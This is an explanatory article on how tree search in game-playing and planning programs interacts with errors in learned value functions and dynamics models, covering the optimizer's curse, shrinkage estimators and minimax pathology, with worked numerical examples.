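# How Tree Search Amplifies Errors in Learned Value Functions and Dynamics Models

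## How a planner uses learned values and a learned model

A planner is a program that picks an action by working out what several candidate actions would lead to. Chess engines and some robot-control programs are planners. Most planners use tree search. The program starts from the present situation, generates the available actions, then the actions available after each of those, and so on, until it has a branching set of possible futures with a score for each. It can rarely follow a future to its end because there are too many possibilities. Chess has roughly 10⁴⁷ possible positions, by the estimate in *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026), a textbook on game-playing programs. The program therefore needs a way to estimate how good an unfinished future is, and the strongest game programs of the past decade usually use a neural network for this. Networks make mistakes, and a search that compares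 thousands of futures and keeps the one with the best score will tend to keep futures whose scores are too high. Search can also repair a network's mistakes, which is the reason for using it.

### States, actions, rewards and values

These terms come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from reward. A *state* is a complete description of the situation, such as a board position and the side to move. An *action* takes the agent from one state to the next. A *reward* is a number the agent receives along the way. In chess the only reward comes at the end (+1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss), whereas in a video game the agent can score points throughout. A reward k steps later is multiplied by γᵏ, where the *discount* γ is a number from 0 to 1, so a γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less. MuZero, a DeepMind program for board games and Atari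 video games, uses a γ of 1 for board games and 0.997 for Atari, where a point scored 100 steps later counts as about 0.74 of a point now (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019, *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*).

The *value* of a state is the discounted sum of rewards that the agent can expect from there on, given the way it will act. Values let a planner stop early. If it simulates k steps and then stops at state s, the score of the plan is

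G = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ + γᵏv(s)

where r₁ to rₖ are the rewards along the way and v(s) is an estimate of everything that comes after. An *evaluator* is any function that scores a position, a state or a plan. A *value function* is an evaluator that predicts the total future reward from a state, or the chance of winning from it. To know which state follows which action, the planner also needs a *dynamics model*. In chess the rules are the dynamics model, and they are exact. For a robot, or for a video game known only through its screen, the program usually has to learn one.

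### Minimax on a small tree

The classical search for two-player games is minimax. The program generates every line of play to a fixed depth, applies the evaluator to the positions at the bottom (the *leaves*), and passes the scores back up. Each position takes the highest score among its successors if the planner is to move, and the lowest if the opponent is. A typical chess position has about 35 moves, so looking four moves ahead, two by each side, produces 35⁴ or about 1.5 million leaves. Alpha-beta pruning, which *Minibal* (2026) calls the standard improvement, skips branches that cannot influence the decision.

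In an invented game, the planner has two moves, A and B, and the opponent has two replies to each. After A, reply a1 leaves the planner with a 0.8 chance of winning and a2 leaves 0.6. After B, reply b1 leaves 0.8 and b2 leaves 0.3. If these scores are correct, a good opponent answers A with a2 and B with b2, so A is worth 0.6, B is worth 0.3, and A is the right move.

Now suppose the evaluator, applied directly to the positions after A and B, gives 0.6 for A, which is right, and 0.7 for B, which is wrong because the network's estimate fails to account for b2. A planner that looks one move ahead plays B. A planner that looks two moves ahead takes the minimum of each pair, gets 0.6 for A and 0.3 for B, and plays A, so the extra depth corrects the evaluator's error.

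### Monte Carlo tree search on the same tree

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which Rémi Coulom introduced in 2006 for the game of Go, grows a tree one position at a time instead of searching to a fixed depth. It does this by repeating a short cycle, typically hundreds or thousands of times per move. The number of positions it evaluates before moving, its *visits*, measures the search effort. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, used 800 visits per move in training.

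The cycle begins with *selection*. From the root, the program walks down the tree that it has built so far. In each state it takes the action with the highest total of

Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + n(a))

Q(a) is the average score returned through action a, from the side of the player to move. n(a) is the number of visits to that action, N is the total for all actions in that state, and c is a constant. P(a) is the *policy prior*, the probability that a network assigns to the action before any search. The second term is a bonus for actions that the network rates as plausible but the search has seldom tried, and it shrinks as n(a) grows. An older form of the rule had no prior and a differently shaped bonus. Weichart (2025), in *Variance-Aware Prior-Based Tree Policies for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, calls the version with the prior the de facto standard and says its designers seem to have found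 it by experiment, without a derivation.

The walk ends at a position that is new to the tree. In the *evaluation* step, the network scores this position and supplies priors for the actions available in it. Early MCTS programs instead played random moves to the end of the game and used the result. In the *backup* step, the program includes the score in the average of every action on the path and raises each action's visit count by one. When the allotted visits are used up, it plays the most-visited action rather than the one with the highest average because, as Plaat explains, a high average may rest on very few visits.

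On the small tree, let the network's priors be 0.4 for A, 0.6 for B and 0.5 for each reply, and let c be 1. An untried action starts with Q = 0. Ties go to the action with the higher prior, or to the first-named action if the priors are equal. The tree stops at the opponent's reply, so a repeated visit to a leaf returns the same score.

| Visit | Path | Score returned | Average for A | Average for B |
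|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | 0.7 | – | 0.700 |
| 2 | B, b1 | 0.8 | – | 0.750 |
| 3 | B, b2 | 0.3 | – | 0.600 |
| 4 | B, b2 | 0.3 | – | 0.525 |
| 5 | A | 0.6 | 0.600 | 0.525 |
| 6 | A, a1 | 0.8 | 0.700 | 0.525 |
| 7 | A, a2 | 0.6 | 0.667 | 0.525 |
| 8 | A, a2 | 0.6 | 0.650 | 0.525 |
| 9 | A, a2 | 0.6 | 0.640 | 0.525 |

The search switches from B to A at visit 5 because A then has the higher total. After four visits, A's total is 0 + 0.4 × 2 / 1 = 0.80 and B's is 0.525 + 0.6 × 2 / 5 = 0.765. A program that stopped after four visits would play B, while one that stopped after nine would play A, by five visits to four. The tenth visit goes to B and evens the count, but by the thirteenth A leads eight to five.

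Both methods choose the same move but score it differently. Minimax gives A exactly 0.60, while MCTS gives it 0.64 after nine visits because its average still includes the 0.8 from a1, a reply that a good opponent would never choose. As a2 receives more visits, the average falls towards 0.60. Plaat cites a 2006 proof that MCTS with the older selection rule eventually converges to the minimax value.

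Minimax and averaging also pass on errors differently. Minimax gives the root the score of a single leaf, including all of that leaf's error. Silver and colleagues argue that averaging suits neural networks better because the errors of many leaves tend to cancel, while minimax carries the largest errors to the root. They offer this as an explanation of AlphaZero's success but do not test it separately. The errors can cancel only if they differ from leaf to leaf and the visits are spread over many leaves. If a network misjudges a whole family of positions in the same direction, averaging their values does not remove the error.

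### Four places where errors enter

The most obvious use of learned values is at the leaves of the search tree. An error in v(s) enters the plan's score with weight γᵏ, where k is the leaf's depth, so it counts in full in a board game, where γ is usually 1. In MCTS, the error also affects what the search samples next. *Is Monte Carlo Tree Search Just Every-Visit Monte Carlo Control?* (2026) reduces the algorithm to a loop in which each returned score updates an average and the averages determine what to sample next. An overrated position therefore attracts visits, and if the positions below it are overrated too, those visits do not expose the error.

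The *policy prior* contributes no score, but it determines which scores the search collects. Suppose the network gives the best move a prior of 0.001 while the current favourite has an average of 0.6. With c = 1, the untried move's total is 0.001 × √N, which reaches 0.6 only after about 360,000 visits. MuZero's version of the formula lets c grow slowly with the visit count, and its published constants reduce the number to about 54,000, still far more than a search of 800 visits allows. *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* (Grill et al., 2020) also notes that some actions need a large budget before the search samples them even once.

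Predicted transitions can be wrong when a planner learns its dynamics model. AlphaZero searches with the exact rules of the game, while MuZero uses a learned model that predicts the next internal summary of the state from the current summary and an action. If that prediction is wrong, even an accurate value estimate for the predicted state is useless, because the real action does not lead there. MuZero also checks which moves are legal only at the root of the search tree. Deeper in the tree, it relies on the network to give illegal moves a low prior, and it can continue searching past the end of a game.

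The planner adds *predicted rewards* directly to the plan's score. If the predicted reward is 0.1 too high at each of five steps, the score is about 0.5 too high, even if the value at the leaf is exact.

### Three claims to keep apart

Plaat's book uses "search pathology" for two failures that are easy to confuse. In one passage it means that deep minimax search enlarges the noise in its leaf scores, and in another it means that searching deeper gives worse answers. These are separate claims, because a noisy score at the root need not change the move.

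An *inflated estimate* is a planner's score for its chosen plan that exceeds the plan's true value. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) defines *lookahead pathology* as more search leading to worse decisions. An *uncorrected error* is an evaluator's mistake that search fails to remove but does not cause or worsen.

Each of them can occur alone in the small tree. The true values are still 0.6 for A and 0.3 for B, and minimax searches first one move ahead, then two. The evaluator's scores can be wrong only for A and the reply a2.

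| Case | Scores for A and B, one move ahead | Score for a2 (true value 0.6) | Scores for A and B, two moves ahead | Move chosen, one then two moves ahead | Final score and true value of that move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflated estimate | 0.6, 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7, 0.3 | A, then A | 0.7, true 0.6 |
| Lookahead pathology | 0.6, 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2, 0.3 | A, then B | 0.3, true 0.3 |
| Uncorrected error | 0.2, 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2, 0.3 | B, then B | 0.3, true 0.3 |

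In the top row, the deeper search changes a correct score of 0.6 to 0.7, which would mislead someone using the score to forecast results, but the planner still plays the right move. In the middle row, an underrated leaf makes the planner switch from the right move to the wrong one. Its score for the wrong move is exactly right, so comparing predicted with actual results would not reveal the mistake. The bottom row uses the same two-move search as the middle row, but the evaluator was already wrong about A before the search began, so the extra depth neither helped nor hurt.

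Each claim therefore needs its own test. To find inflated estimates, one compares the planner's scores with the results of carrying out its plans. To find lookahead pathology, one varies the amount of search and measures decision quality. To find an uncorrected error, one takes a mistake that the network makes without search and checks whether it remains when search is added. A well-known example of an uncorrected error comes from *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2023), which describes an opponent trained specifically to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo lost to this opponent when playing without search, and still lost 72% of games at ten million visits per move. This is strong evidence that search can leave a blind spot in place, but it is not evidence that search made KataGo worse.

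The failures can also happen together. Suppose the one-move scores are again correct and the evaluator is wrong only about b2, giving it 0.9 instead of the true 0.3. A two-move search then scores B at 0.8, the lower of 0.8 and 0.9, and A at 0.6. This one wrong leaf out of four makes the planner choose B over A, the right move, and report a score of 0.8 for a move worth 0.3.

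## Why choosing the highest estimate selects errors

In the last example, one badly scored leaf was enough to mislead the planner. This can happen even if the evaluator's errors are positive as often as negative, because the planner takes the plan with the highest score, and a plan is more likely to score highest if its error is positive. Decision analysts call this the *optimizer's curse*, after Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). Van Hasselt (2013) notes in *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* that researchers in several fields found the same bias independently. It resembles the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize.

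### The maximum of noisy estimates

Let n options have true values μ₁ to μₙ, and let V₁ to Vₙ be the planner's estimates of them. Assume that each estimate is *unbiased*, so that its errors average to zero. Call the truly best option m and the option with the highest estimate k. The planner chooses k. By definition Vₖ is at least as large as Vₘ, and the average of Vₘ is μₘ, so

E[Vₖ] ≥ E[Vₘ] = μₘ ≥ E[μₖ]

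where E means the average over many repetitions. The expected maximum of the estimates is therefore at least the true maximum, and the true maximum is at least the average true value of what the planner gets. Van Hasselt shows that E[Vₖ] equals μₘ only if every truly best option is certain to get the top estimate. If noise can ever lift a worse option to the top, or separate two equally good ones, the inequality is strict.

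The proof does not require the errors to be normal or independent, and it also covers choices from a continuous range, such as the force a robot applies. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives the same bias for any decision that minimises an objective computed from sampled data. A trained neural network gives the same position the same score every time, so its error there is fixed. "Unbiased" must therefore refer to the average error over many positions, or over many networks trained on different data. A single decision can still turn out better than predicted.

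The bias is easiest to calculate when all options are equally good and the errors are independent and normal with standard deviation σ. The highest estimate is then too high by an average of 0.56σ with two options, 0.85σ with three and 1.54σ with ten, according to Smith and Winkler's figures, which Ben-Haim (2019) reproduces in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. The average excess is 2.51σ with 100 options and 3.24σ with 1,000. For larger sets, *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* approximates the excess for n options, in units of σ, as (0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴, which is about 4.87 for a million options.

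Van Hasselt simulated a website with 1,000 advertisements, all with a true click rate of 50%, and 100,000 visitors. Each advertisement was shown 100 times, so its observed rate had a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. On average, the highest observed rate was more than 15 points above the true rate. This agrees with the expected maximum of 1,000 normal draws, which is about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, or 16 points here.

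For normal errors of a given size, the bias is largest when the options are equally good. Smith and Winkler also considered three options worth −Δ, 0 and Δ, with the same unit noise. A simulation error made their original figures for the bias wrong, and their 2007 correction roughly doubled some of them.

| Gap Δ between neighbouring options | Average overrating of the chosen option | Chance of choosing the best |
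|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

The original paper had 0.22 instead of 0.54 at Δ = 1. The bias therefore persists until the options are several noise widths apart. Heavy-tailed errors can also make the bias grow much faster with n than normally distributed errors do.

### When the choice itself suffers

A choice can be good even if its score is inflated, as *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistician's post on decision trees, points out. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomised experiments, distinguishes the overstatement of the winner's value from *regret*, the value lost by not choosing the best option. The best statistical correction depends on which of the two one wants to reduce.

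If all the estimates are equally noisy, the errors are independent, and nothing distinguishes the options beforehand, no other rule that uses the same scores does better on average than taking the highest estimate. The planner will still be wrong sometimes, such as 27% of the time at Δ = 1. Considering more options helps. If the true values vary across options with standard deviation 1, the same as the noise, the winner among ten options scores 2.18 above the average option and is really worth 1.09 more. With 1,000 options, it scores 4.58 above the average and is worth 2.29 more, so the overestimate and the real gain both roughly double.

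Unequal noise changes this. Let one option be worth 1, and let the planner know that exactly. Let k other options be worth 0, each with an independent error of standard deviation 1. A noisy option beats the good one if its error exceeds 1, which has a probability of 0.159. All k of them stay below 1 with probability 0.841ᵏ, so the planner errs with probability

1 − 0.841ᵏ

The planner makes a mistake 16% of the time for k = 1, 58% for k = 5 and 97% for k = 20. At k = 20, its choices have an average score of about 1.9 but an average value of 0.03. Adding candidates makes the decisions worse here, the kind of failure called lookahead pathology. A planner that ignored the noisy options would never make a mistake.

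A reader's comment under *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example with random draws. One box has a label of 50 coins that is accurate to within one coin. Nine others hold 45 coins each, but their labels can be off by as much as 19. The nine labels came out as 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. Five of them are higher than the accurate box's label, and choosing the highest, 60, yields 45 coins.

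One remedy is to equalize the noise in the estimates before comparing them. *Extreme Population Selection under Multistage Sampling design With Applications* (2026), a statistics paper on identifying the most extreme of several populations, recommends sample sizes that give every estimate the same variance. An option whose measurements have three times the standard deviation of another's then needs nine times as many measurements. A planner can do this when the noise comes from random playouts or chance events. Evaluating the same position repeatedly with a fixed network doesn't help, because the score doesn't change.

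### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's own remedy is to treat a score as evidence about an option's value and to combine it with what one believed beforehand. Suppose that the true values of comparable options vary around a mean μ₀ with standard deviation σ₀, and that the score V has a normal error with standard deviation σ. The best estimate of the true value is then

v̂ = αV + (1 − α)μ₀, with α = σ₀² / (σ₀² + σ²)

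Statisticians call this the *posterior mean* and the adjustment *shrinkage*, because it pulls the score towards μ₀. *Posterior mean* (2026) gives it as a weighted average in which V has weight 1/σ² and μ₀ has weight 1/σ₀². If the noise is as large as the real variation, α is 0.5 and the score moves halfway to μ₀, while with no noise α is 1 and the score does not change.

*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) proves that a planner which ranks options by v̂ is not disappointed on average. An option's v̂ is defined as its average true value given the scores the planner has seen. This holds for every option, including the one with the highest v̂, so selecting that option introduces no bias. Its true value is also, on average, at least as high as that of the option with the highest raw score. The raw score V is right on average over repeated estimates of one option whose value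 is fixed, but it is not the average true value given the scores, which a planner needs because it knows the scores and has to infer the value.

In the example with one exact option, let the planner assume μ₀ = 0, which is correct for the noisy options, and try several values of σ₀:

| Assumed σ₀ | α for noisy options | Score a noisy option needs to win | Error rate, k = 1 | Error rate, k = 5 | Error rate, k = 20 |
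|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shrinkage | 1 | 1 | 16% | 58% | 97% |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.25 | 11% | 43% | 89% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 2% | 11% | 37% |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 5 | under 0.001% | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |

The noisy options all have the same true value, so a smaller σ₀ is more accurate and works better. A wrong μ₀ can do harm. If μ₀, the assumed typical value of these options, were 2 and σ₀ were 1, a noisy option would win with any score above 0, and the error rate at k = 5 would rise from 58% to 97%.

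The correction therefore requires knowing the mean and spread of the true values and the size of each option's error. If the errors are all the same size and the options share one μ₀ and σ₀, shrinkage lowers the winner's score without changing which option wins. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), who work on online experiments, warn in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* that the method is sensitive to the assumed distribution of true values, and arguably more so after selection. In the paper's 2026 version, they simulate 10,000 experiments and keep those whose results pass a significance test. Among those kept, the raw estimates are too high and the shrunken ones are unbiased, but the simulation assumes exactly the distribution that generated the data.

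With many estimates, a planner can learn part of this from the estimates themselves. For normal errors with standard deviation σ, *Tweedie's formula* is v̂ = V + σ² · d/dV ln f(V), where f is the distribution of all the scores, good and bad options together. Where high scores quickly become rare, the slope of ln f is steeply negative and the formula lowers the score a lot. In *An Empirical Bayes Method for Chi-Squared Data*, Du and Hu (2019) say the formula's main advantage is that it needs no separate assumption about the true values. It still needs σ, and a value network usually outputs a score without any measure of its error, so a planner has to estimate σ another way, for instance from how much several networks disagree.

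A simpler method does not require μ₀, σ₀ or σ, but it needs two independent estimates of each option. The planner uses one estimate of each option to make its choice, then reports the other estimate of the chosen option. The reported score is unbiased because its error did not affect the choice. The method does not improve the choice, and the reported score tends to fall below the value of the best option because the planner sometimes chooses a worse one.

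### Correlated errors

The errors of neighbouring positions are rarely independent, because one network scores them all and they share most of their features. Smith and Winkler illustrate the effect with two equally good options, each scored either one unit too high or one unit too low with equal probability. If the errors are independent, at least one score is too high in three cases out of four, and the chosen option is overrated by half a unit on average. If both scores always err in the same direction, the average overrating is zero. If they always err in opposite directions, the chosen option is always overrated by one unit.

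If the errors are normal and every pair has the same positive correlation ρ, each error is the sum of a part common to all options and an independent part of its own. The common part shifts every score equally, so it does not affect the choice. The independent parts have a standard deviation of σ√(1 − ρ), so at ρ = 0.9 the bias for 1,000 options of equal true value falls from 3.24σ to about 1.0σ. Shrinkage with the full σ would then be too strong, because it would treat the differences between options as noisier than they are.

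Errors can also be shared within groups of options but independent between groups, which reduces the bias without removing it. If 1,000 plans fall into ten groups of 100 and every plan in a group has the same error, the planner is in effect choosing among ten options. Its bias is then 1.54σ, less than half of what it would be with 1,000 independent errors.

### How many candidates a tree offers

If every state has b available actions, a planner that scores every d-step plan and takes the best is choosing among bᵈ estimates. With ten actions per state and equally good plans, the overrating is 1.54σ at depth 1, 2.51σ at depth 2, 3.24σ at depth 3 and 4.39σ at depth 5. At depth 10 there are ten billion plans, and *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives about 6.45σ. It also gives an upper bound of σ√(2 ln n) for n candidates, which becomes σ√(2d ln b) for a tree. The number of plans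 grows exponentially with depth, but the bound grows only with the square root of depth, so searching four times as deep doubles it.

Discounting reduces this effect when the errors are in the leaf values, because an error at depth d is multiplied by γᵈ. With γ = 0.9 and ten actions, the overrating is 1.38σ at depth 1, rises to about 2.6σ at depth 5 and falls to 2.25σ at depth 10. Board games usually use γ = 1, and the overrating then keeps rising with depth.

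Real searches seldom reach bᵈ independent candidates. Different sequences of actions can lead to the same state, pruning removes branches, and a search with 800 visits scores at most 800 positions. In a two-player game, the search takes the minimum on the opponent's turns, which selects scores that are too low and offsets part of the upward bias.

Averaging over chance events does not reduce this bias. If a planner faces one of 100 random situations and then chooses between two equally good actions, each estimated with unit noise, it overrates its choice by 0.56 on average in every situation, so the average over all 100 is too high by the same amount. Averaging cancels errors that are as often negative as positive, but the planner tends to select positive errors before it averages. *The optimizer's curse* describes this for decision trees in general, where a person can make a sound decision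 at each branch and still overestimate the value of the whole tree. If a program then trains its value function on these overestimates, the bias passes into the next round of estimates.

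## Game trees in which deeper search gives worse moves

In some games, a deeper minimax search picks worse moves, even though its evaluator is right about most positions. This is called *minimax pathology*, and it is the oldest known form of lookahead pathology. *Avoiding game-tree pathology in 2-player adversarial search* (Zuckerman, Wilson and Nau, 2018) recounts that D. F. Beal and Dana Nau discovered it independently around 1980. The discovery was surprising because chess and checkers programs played better the deeper they searched.

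### How minimax enlarges leaf errors

In a game without draws, every position is either won or lost for the player to move. A position is won if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, and lost if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent. Suppose each position has ten moves and the evaluator mislabels 5% of positions at random.

Suppose the planner searches one move ahead from a lost position, where all ten moves lead to positions that the opponent wins. If the evaluator wrongly labels even one of them as lost for the opponent, minimax evaluates the original position as a win. All ten labels are right with probability 0.95¹⁰, or 60%, so minimax misjudges the lost position 40% of the time. If the position instead has exactly one winning move, minimax misses the win only when the evaluator mislabels the result of that move and labels the other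 nine correctly, which has a probability of 0.05 × 0.95⁹, or 3%. Without search, the evaluator would be wrong 5% of the time in both cases.

To follow the errors further up the tree, let p be the chance that a lost position gets the label "won", q the chance that a won position gets the label "lost", and k the share of positions that are lost. One more level of minimax with b moves per position changes p and q to

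p′ = 1 − (1 − q)ᵇ

q′ = [(kp + (1 − k)(1 − q))ᵇ − ((1 − k)(1 − q))ᵇ] / (1 − k)

The p′ formula repeats the calculation for the lost position. In the q′ formula, the first power is the chance that every child is labelled "won", correctly or not. The second power removes the cases in which every child really is won, because their parent would then be lost. Luštrek's *Minimax Pathology and Real-Number Minimax Model* gives these formulas, with q′ written as a sum, for the two-valued model that Beal studied. The model assumes that the true values of the leaves are independent of each other and that the evaluator's errors are also independent of each other.

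With ten moves, the share of lost positions stays constant from level to level if k is 0.165. Starting from 5% errors, the formulas give the following figures. The last column is the chance of choosing correctly between one winning and one losing move, with ties broken by a coin flip.

| Levels of minimax below each move | Lost positions labelled "won" | Won positions labelled "lost" | Chance of the right choice |
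|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% | 95% |
| 1 | 40% | 1.3% | 79% |
| 2 | 12% | 20% | 84% |
| 3 | 90% | 0.7% | 55% |
| 4 | 7% | 76% | 58% |
| 5 | nearly 100% | nearly 0% | 50% |

The 1.3% at the first level is lower than the 3% above because some won positions have several winning moves. The large error alternates between the two columns because an error about a won position at one level becomes an error about a lost position at the next. After five levels, minimax labels practically every position "won", and after six it labels practically every position "lost". All the moves then have the same score and the planner has to guess. The decline is much slower with fewer moves per position. With two moves and the same evaluator, the planner still chooses correctly 86% of the time after five levels.

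### Nau's theorem and Pearl's game

*Pathology on Game Trees* (Nau, 1980) proved that deeper search gives worse moves in an infinite class of game trees. In these trees, every position with a real choice has m moves that keep the win and n moves that lose it. The proof assumes that the evaluator's errors are independent and follow the same distribution everywhere. For almost every such distribution, and for all but finitely many values of m and n, as the search gets deeper the chance of choosing a correct move approaches m/(m + n), the same as choosing at random. The theorem applies only when the search stops before the end of the game, because a search that reaches the end uses the true results.

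The evaluator in this theorem can use any finite number of scores, so the problem is not limited to evaluators that label positions as won or lost. Nau traced the problem to ties, which grow more frequent with depth until all moves have the same minimax score. *Pathology on Game Trees Revisited, and an Alternative to Minimaxing* (Nau, 1983) extended the result to evaluators whose errors are partly dependent. If every position has at least some minimum chance of getting the evaluator's top score, and the branching factor (the number of moves per position) is large enough, ties become almost certain as depth increases. With ten moves per position and nearly independent scores, a minimum chance of 17% is enough.

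These trees were mathematical constructions, but Judea Pearl had invented a playable game with similar properties to study the efficiency of search algorithms. Each square of a board gets a 1 or a 0 at random. One player cuts the board vertically into equal sections and keeps one, then the other does the same horizontally, and they alternate until the last square decides the winner. A natural evaluator counts the remaining favourable squares. Nau (1982), in *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games*, calculated exact results for the version in which players choose between two moves each turn. Deeper search generally helped when at most seven moves remained, but it harmed play increasingly often in longer games. This happened even though the evaluator became much more accurate towards the end of the game, which one might expect to favour deeper search.

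Nau then built a variant with the same rules and a different way of filling the board. Every move in the game tree carries a random +1 or −1, and a final square is favourable if the sum along the path to it is positive. Two positions that are one move apart share almost their whole path, so they tend to be similarly strong. For his 1983 paper he simulated 3,200 games for each combination of game length and branching factor. These are the shares of correct choices in games of six moves:

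| Search depth | Independent squares, 2 moves per turn | Independent squares, 6 moves per turn | Similar neighbours, 2 moves per turn | Similar neighbours, 6 moves per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.9% | 61.9% | 93.6% | 98.5% |
| 2 | 80.6% | 60.2% | 95.3% | 99.6% |
| 3 | 82.5% | 59.2% | 97.6% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 83.3% | 56.5% | 98.7% | 99.9% |

Deeper search gives worse moves only in the game with independent squares and six moves per turn. At depths 5 and 6 the planner is always right in all four games because its search reaches the final squares or positions one move away from them.

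### Why chess programs improve with depth

Chess has far more than six moves per turn, and deeper search clearly helps there. Kaindl, in *Minimaxing Theory and Practice*, reports a 1982 tournament that Ken Thompson held between versions of his chess program Belle that differed only in search depth, from three to eight plies, where a *ply* is one move by one player. Their Elo ratings rose from 1,091 to 2,320, about 250 points per ply. A 250-point lead means an expected score of about 81%, and the eight-ply version beat the seven-ply version by 16½ to 3½.

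The most widely accepted explanation for why deeper search helps in real games is that nearby positions have similar values, as Nau's variant suggests. A player who is a queen ahead is usually still winning after most replies. Beal and others came to the same conclusion. According to Kaindl, Beal tested it in the king and pawn against king endgame, for which a complete table of results exists, and found enough similarity to make deeper search beneficial.

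Pearl doubted that the similarity of neighbouring positions was enough to prevent the pathology. He argued that a single stupid move can spoil almost any chess position, so neighbouring positions are less alike than they seem when one considers only sensible moves. Kaindl replied that a program which searches every move looks mostly at stupid ones, so most of its leaves are so good for one side that one more bad move would not change the result. Pearl instead credited games that end early, which give a search some leaves with exact scores. *An Explanation of and Cure for Minimax Pathology* cites a proof that the pathology disappears if each position ends the game with a probability above some threshold. Early endings can explain little in chess, because they made up less than 0.1% of positions in most searches by the program Merlin at a world computer championship, and minimax helps even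 when a search reaches none.

Evaluation errors can also be similar across positions. Zuckerman and colleagues report that Sadikov, Bratko and Kononenko studied the king and rook against king endgame and found that deeper search can make scores less accurate while improving decisions. The evaluator's bias was similar at all the leaves, so it shifted the scores of all the moves by similar amounts and left their order unchanged.

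A second explanation is that chess evaluators use hundreds of values, such as the material advantage in fractions of a pawn, instead of only labelling positions as won or lost. Luštrek modelled this by giving the root a value of 0 and letting each move change the value by a random amount with standard deviation 1. He then added noise with standard deviation 0.2 to the leaves and compared the resulting choices with the correct ones. The planner made fewer mistakes as it searched deeper, both with two moves per position (10,000 trees) and with five (1,000 trees). Static scores from the chess program Crafty roughly matched this model. Over 450,000 positions, the differences between a position's score and those of its successors had a roughly bell-shaped distribution around zero.

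This model differs from Beal's in two ways. First, errors about who is winning become rarer at deeper leaves. The values spread out with depth, so a leaf d moves down is typically about √d away from zero, and noise of 0.2 seldom changes its sign. With normally distributed changes, the chance of a wrong sign is about 6.3% at depth 1, 3.2% at depth 4 and 1.6% at depth 16. Luštrek found that the pathology returned when he kept the values from spreading out by confining them to a range of less than three typical moves on either side of zero. Luštrek, Gams and Bratko argue in *Why Minimax Works* (2005) that this decline in errors is enough to prevent the pathology, even without any similarity between neighbours. Luštrek's later summary, *Pathology in heuristic search*, describes a real-valued version of Beal's model that is otherwise equivalent to the original but is not pathological.

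The other difference is that real-valued minimax removes some of the noise. If a position has two moves of equal value, each scored with an independent normal error of standard deviation 1, the higher score is 0.56 too high on average, as in the optimizer's curse, but its standard deviation is only 0.83. Taking the minimum on the opponent's turn partly cancels the bias and reduces the spread further. Luštrek's explanation for the reduction is that when the evaluator underrates the best move, the second-best move's score can replace it and bring the result closer to the truth. In his calculation with a constant gap between the two moves' values, both the error in the score and the chance of choosing the wrong move fell with search depth.

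It is harder to say how much of the success in chess each explanation accounts for. Pearl calculated that, with independent values, the evaluator's error must fall by more than half at every additional level to avoid the pathology, and in his game it does not fall fast enough. In Luštrek's models, a much smaller reduction seems to be enough when scores are fine-grained. Coarse scores bring the pathology back because each level of minimax keeps only one of the scores of a position's b successors and tends to remove the extremes. An evaluator with few possible scores therefore soon has only two left, and this happens faster when the branching factor is large.

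Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010) studied these causes together in *When is it better not to look ahead?* According to Zuckerman and colleagues, the study found the pathology more likely and more severe with many moves per position, few possible scores and little similarity between neighbouring positions. In two chess endgames, deeper search gave worse decisions in 5.5% to 9.2% of positions, although it helped overall. Kalah, an African game of sowing seeds, was the first real game in which Nau and colleagues saw harm throughout, once there were enough moves per position. To control that number, they changed the rules so that a player could "move" from an empty pit, the game ended after a fixed number of turns, and nobody earned extra turns. These changes make the result weaker evidence about ordinary kalah.

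### Stopping the search where it does harm

If deeper search does harm only in parts of a tree, a planner could stop early there and search deeply elsewhere. *Error Minimizing Minimax* (Wilson, Parker and Nau, 2009) identifies where the harm occurs in games with two moves per position. If an evaluator is wrong 10% of the time, one level of minimax reduces the error to 1% when both moves win and 9% when exactly one does, but raises it to 19% when both lose. Errors therefore grow only at lost positions, which occur in every game that both sides can win. Even there, one more level of search may undo the damage. If the opponent has two winning replies to each move from a lost position, the error after each move is 1%, and the lost position's error is about 2%.

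The *error-minimizing minimax* algorithm keeps an estimated error rate beside each score. At each position, it uses either the searched score or the evaluator's direct score, whichever has the lower estimated error rate. In the paper's example, search labels a position "won" with a 19% error rate, so the algorithm uses the direct label, which has a 10% error rate. At the root, one level up, the chance of a wrong label is 9.1%, compared with 17.3% for ordinary minimax.

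Zuckerman and colleagues tested error-minimizing minimax on 5,000 of Pearl's 11-turn games, using an evaluator with a 20% error rate. At depth 7 it made over 20% more correct decisions than minimax, whose results got worse with depth. It also won more games of modified kalah than minimax at every depth they tried, with 10,000 random starting boards per depth. These comparisons gave both algorithms the same depth, but error-minimizing minimax searches less deeply in the same computing time. It cannot use alpha-beta pruning because it needs the errors of the branches that pruning would skip. It also assumes independent errors, but an evaluator that misjudges a position often misjudges the positions that follow it. For kalah, the researchers found a suitable error rate by trial and error.

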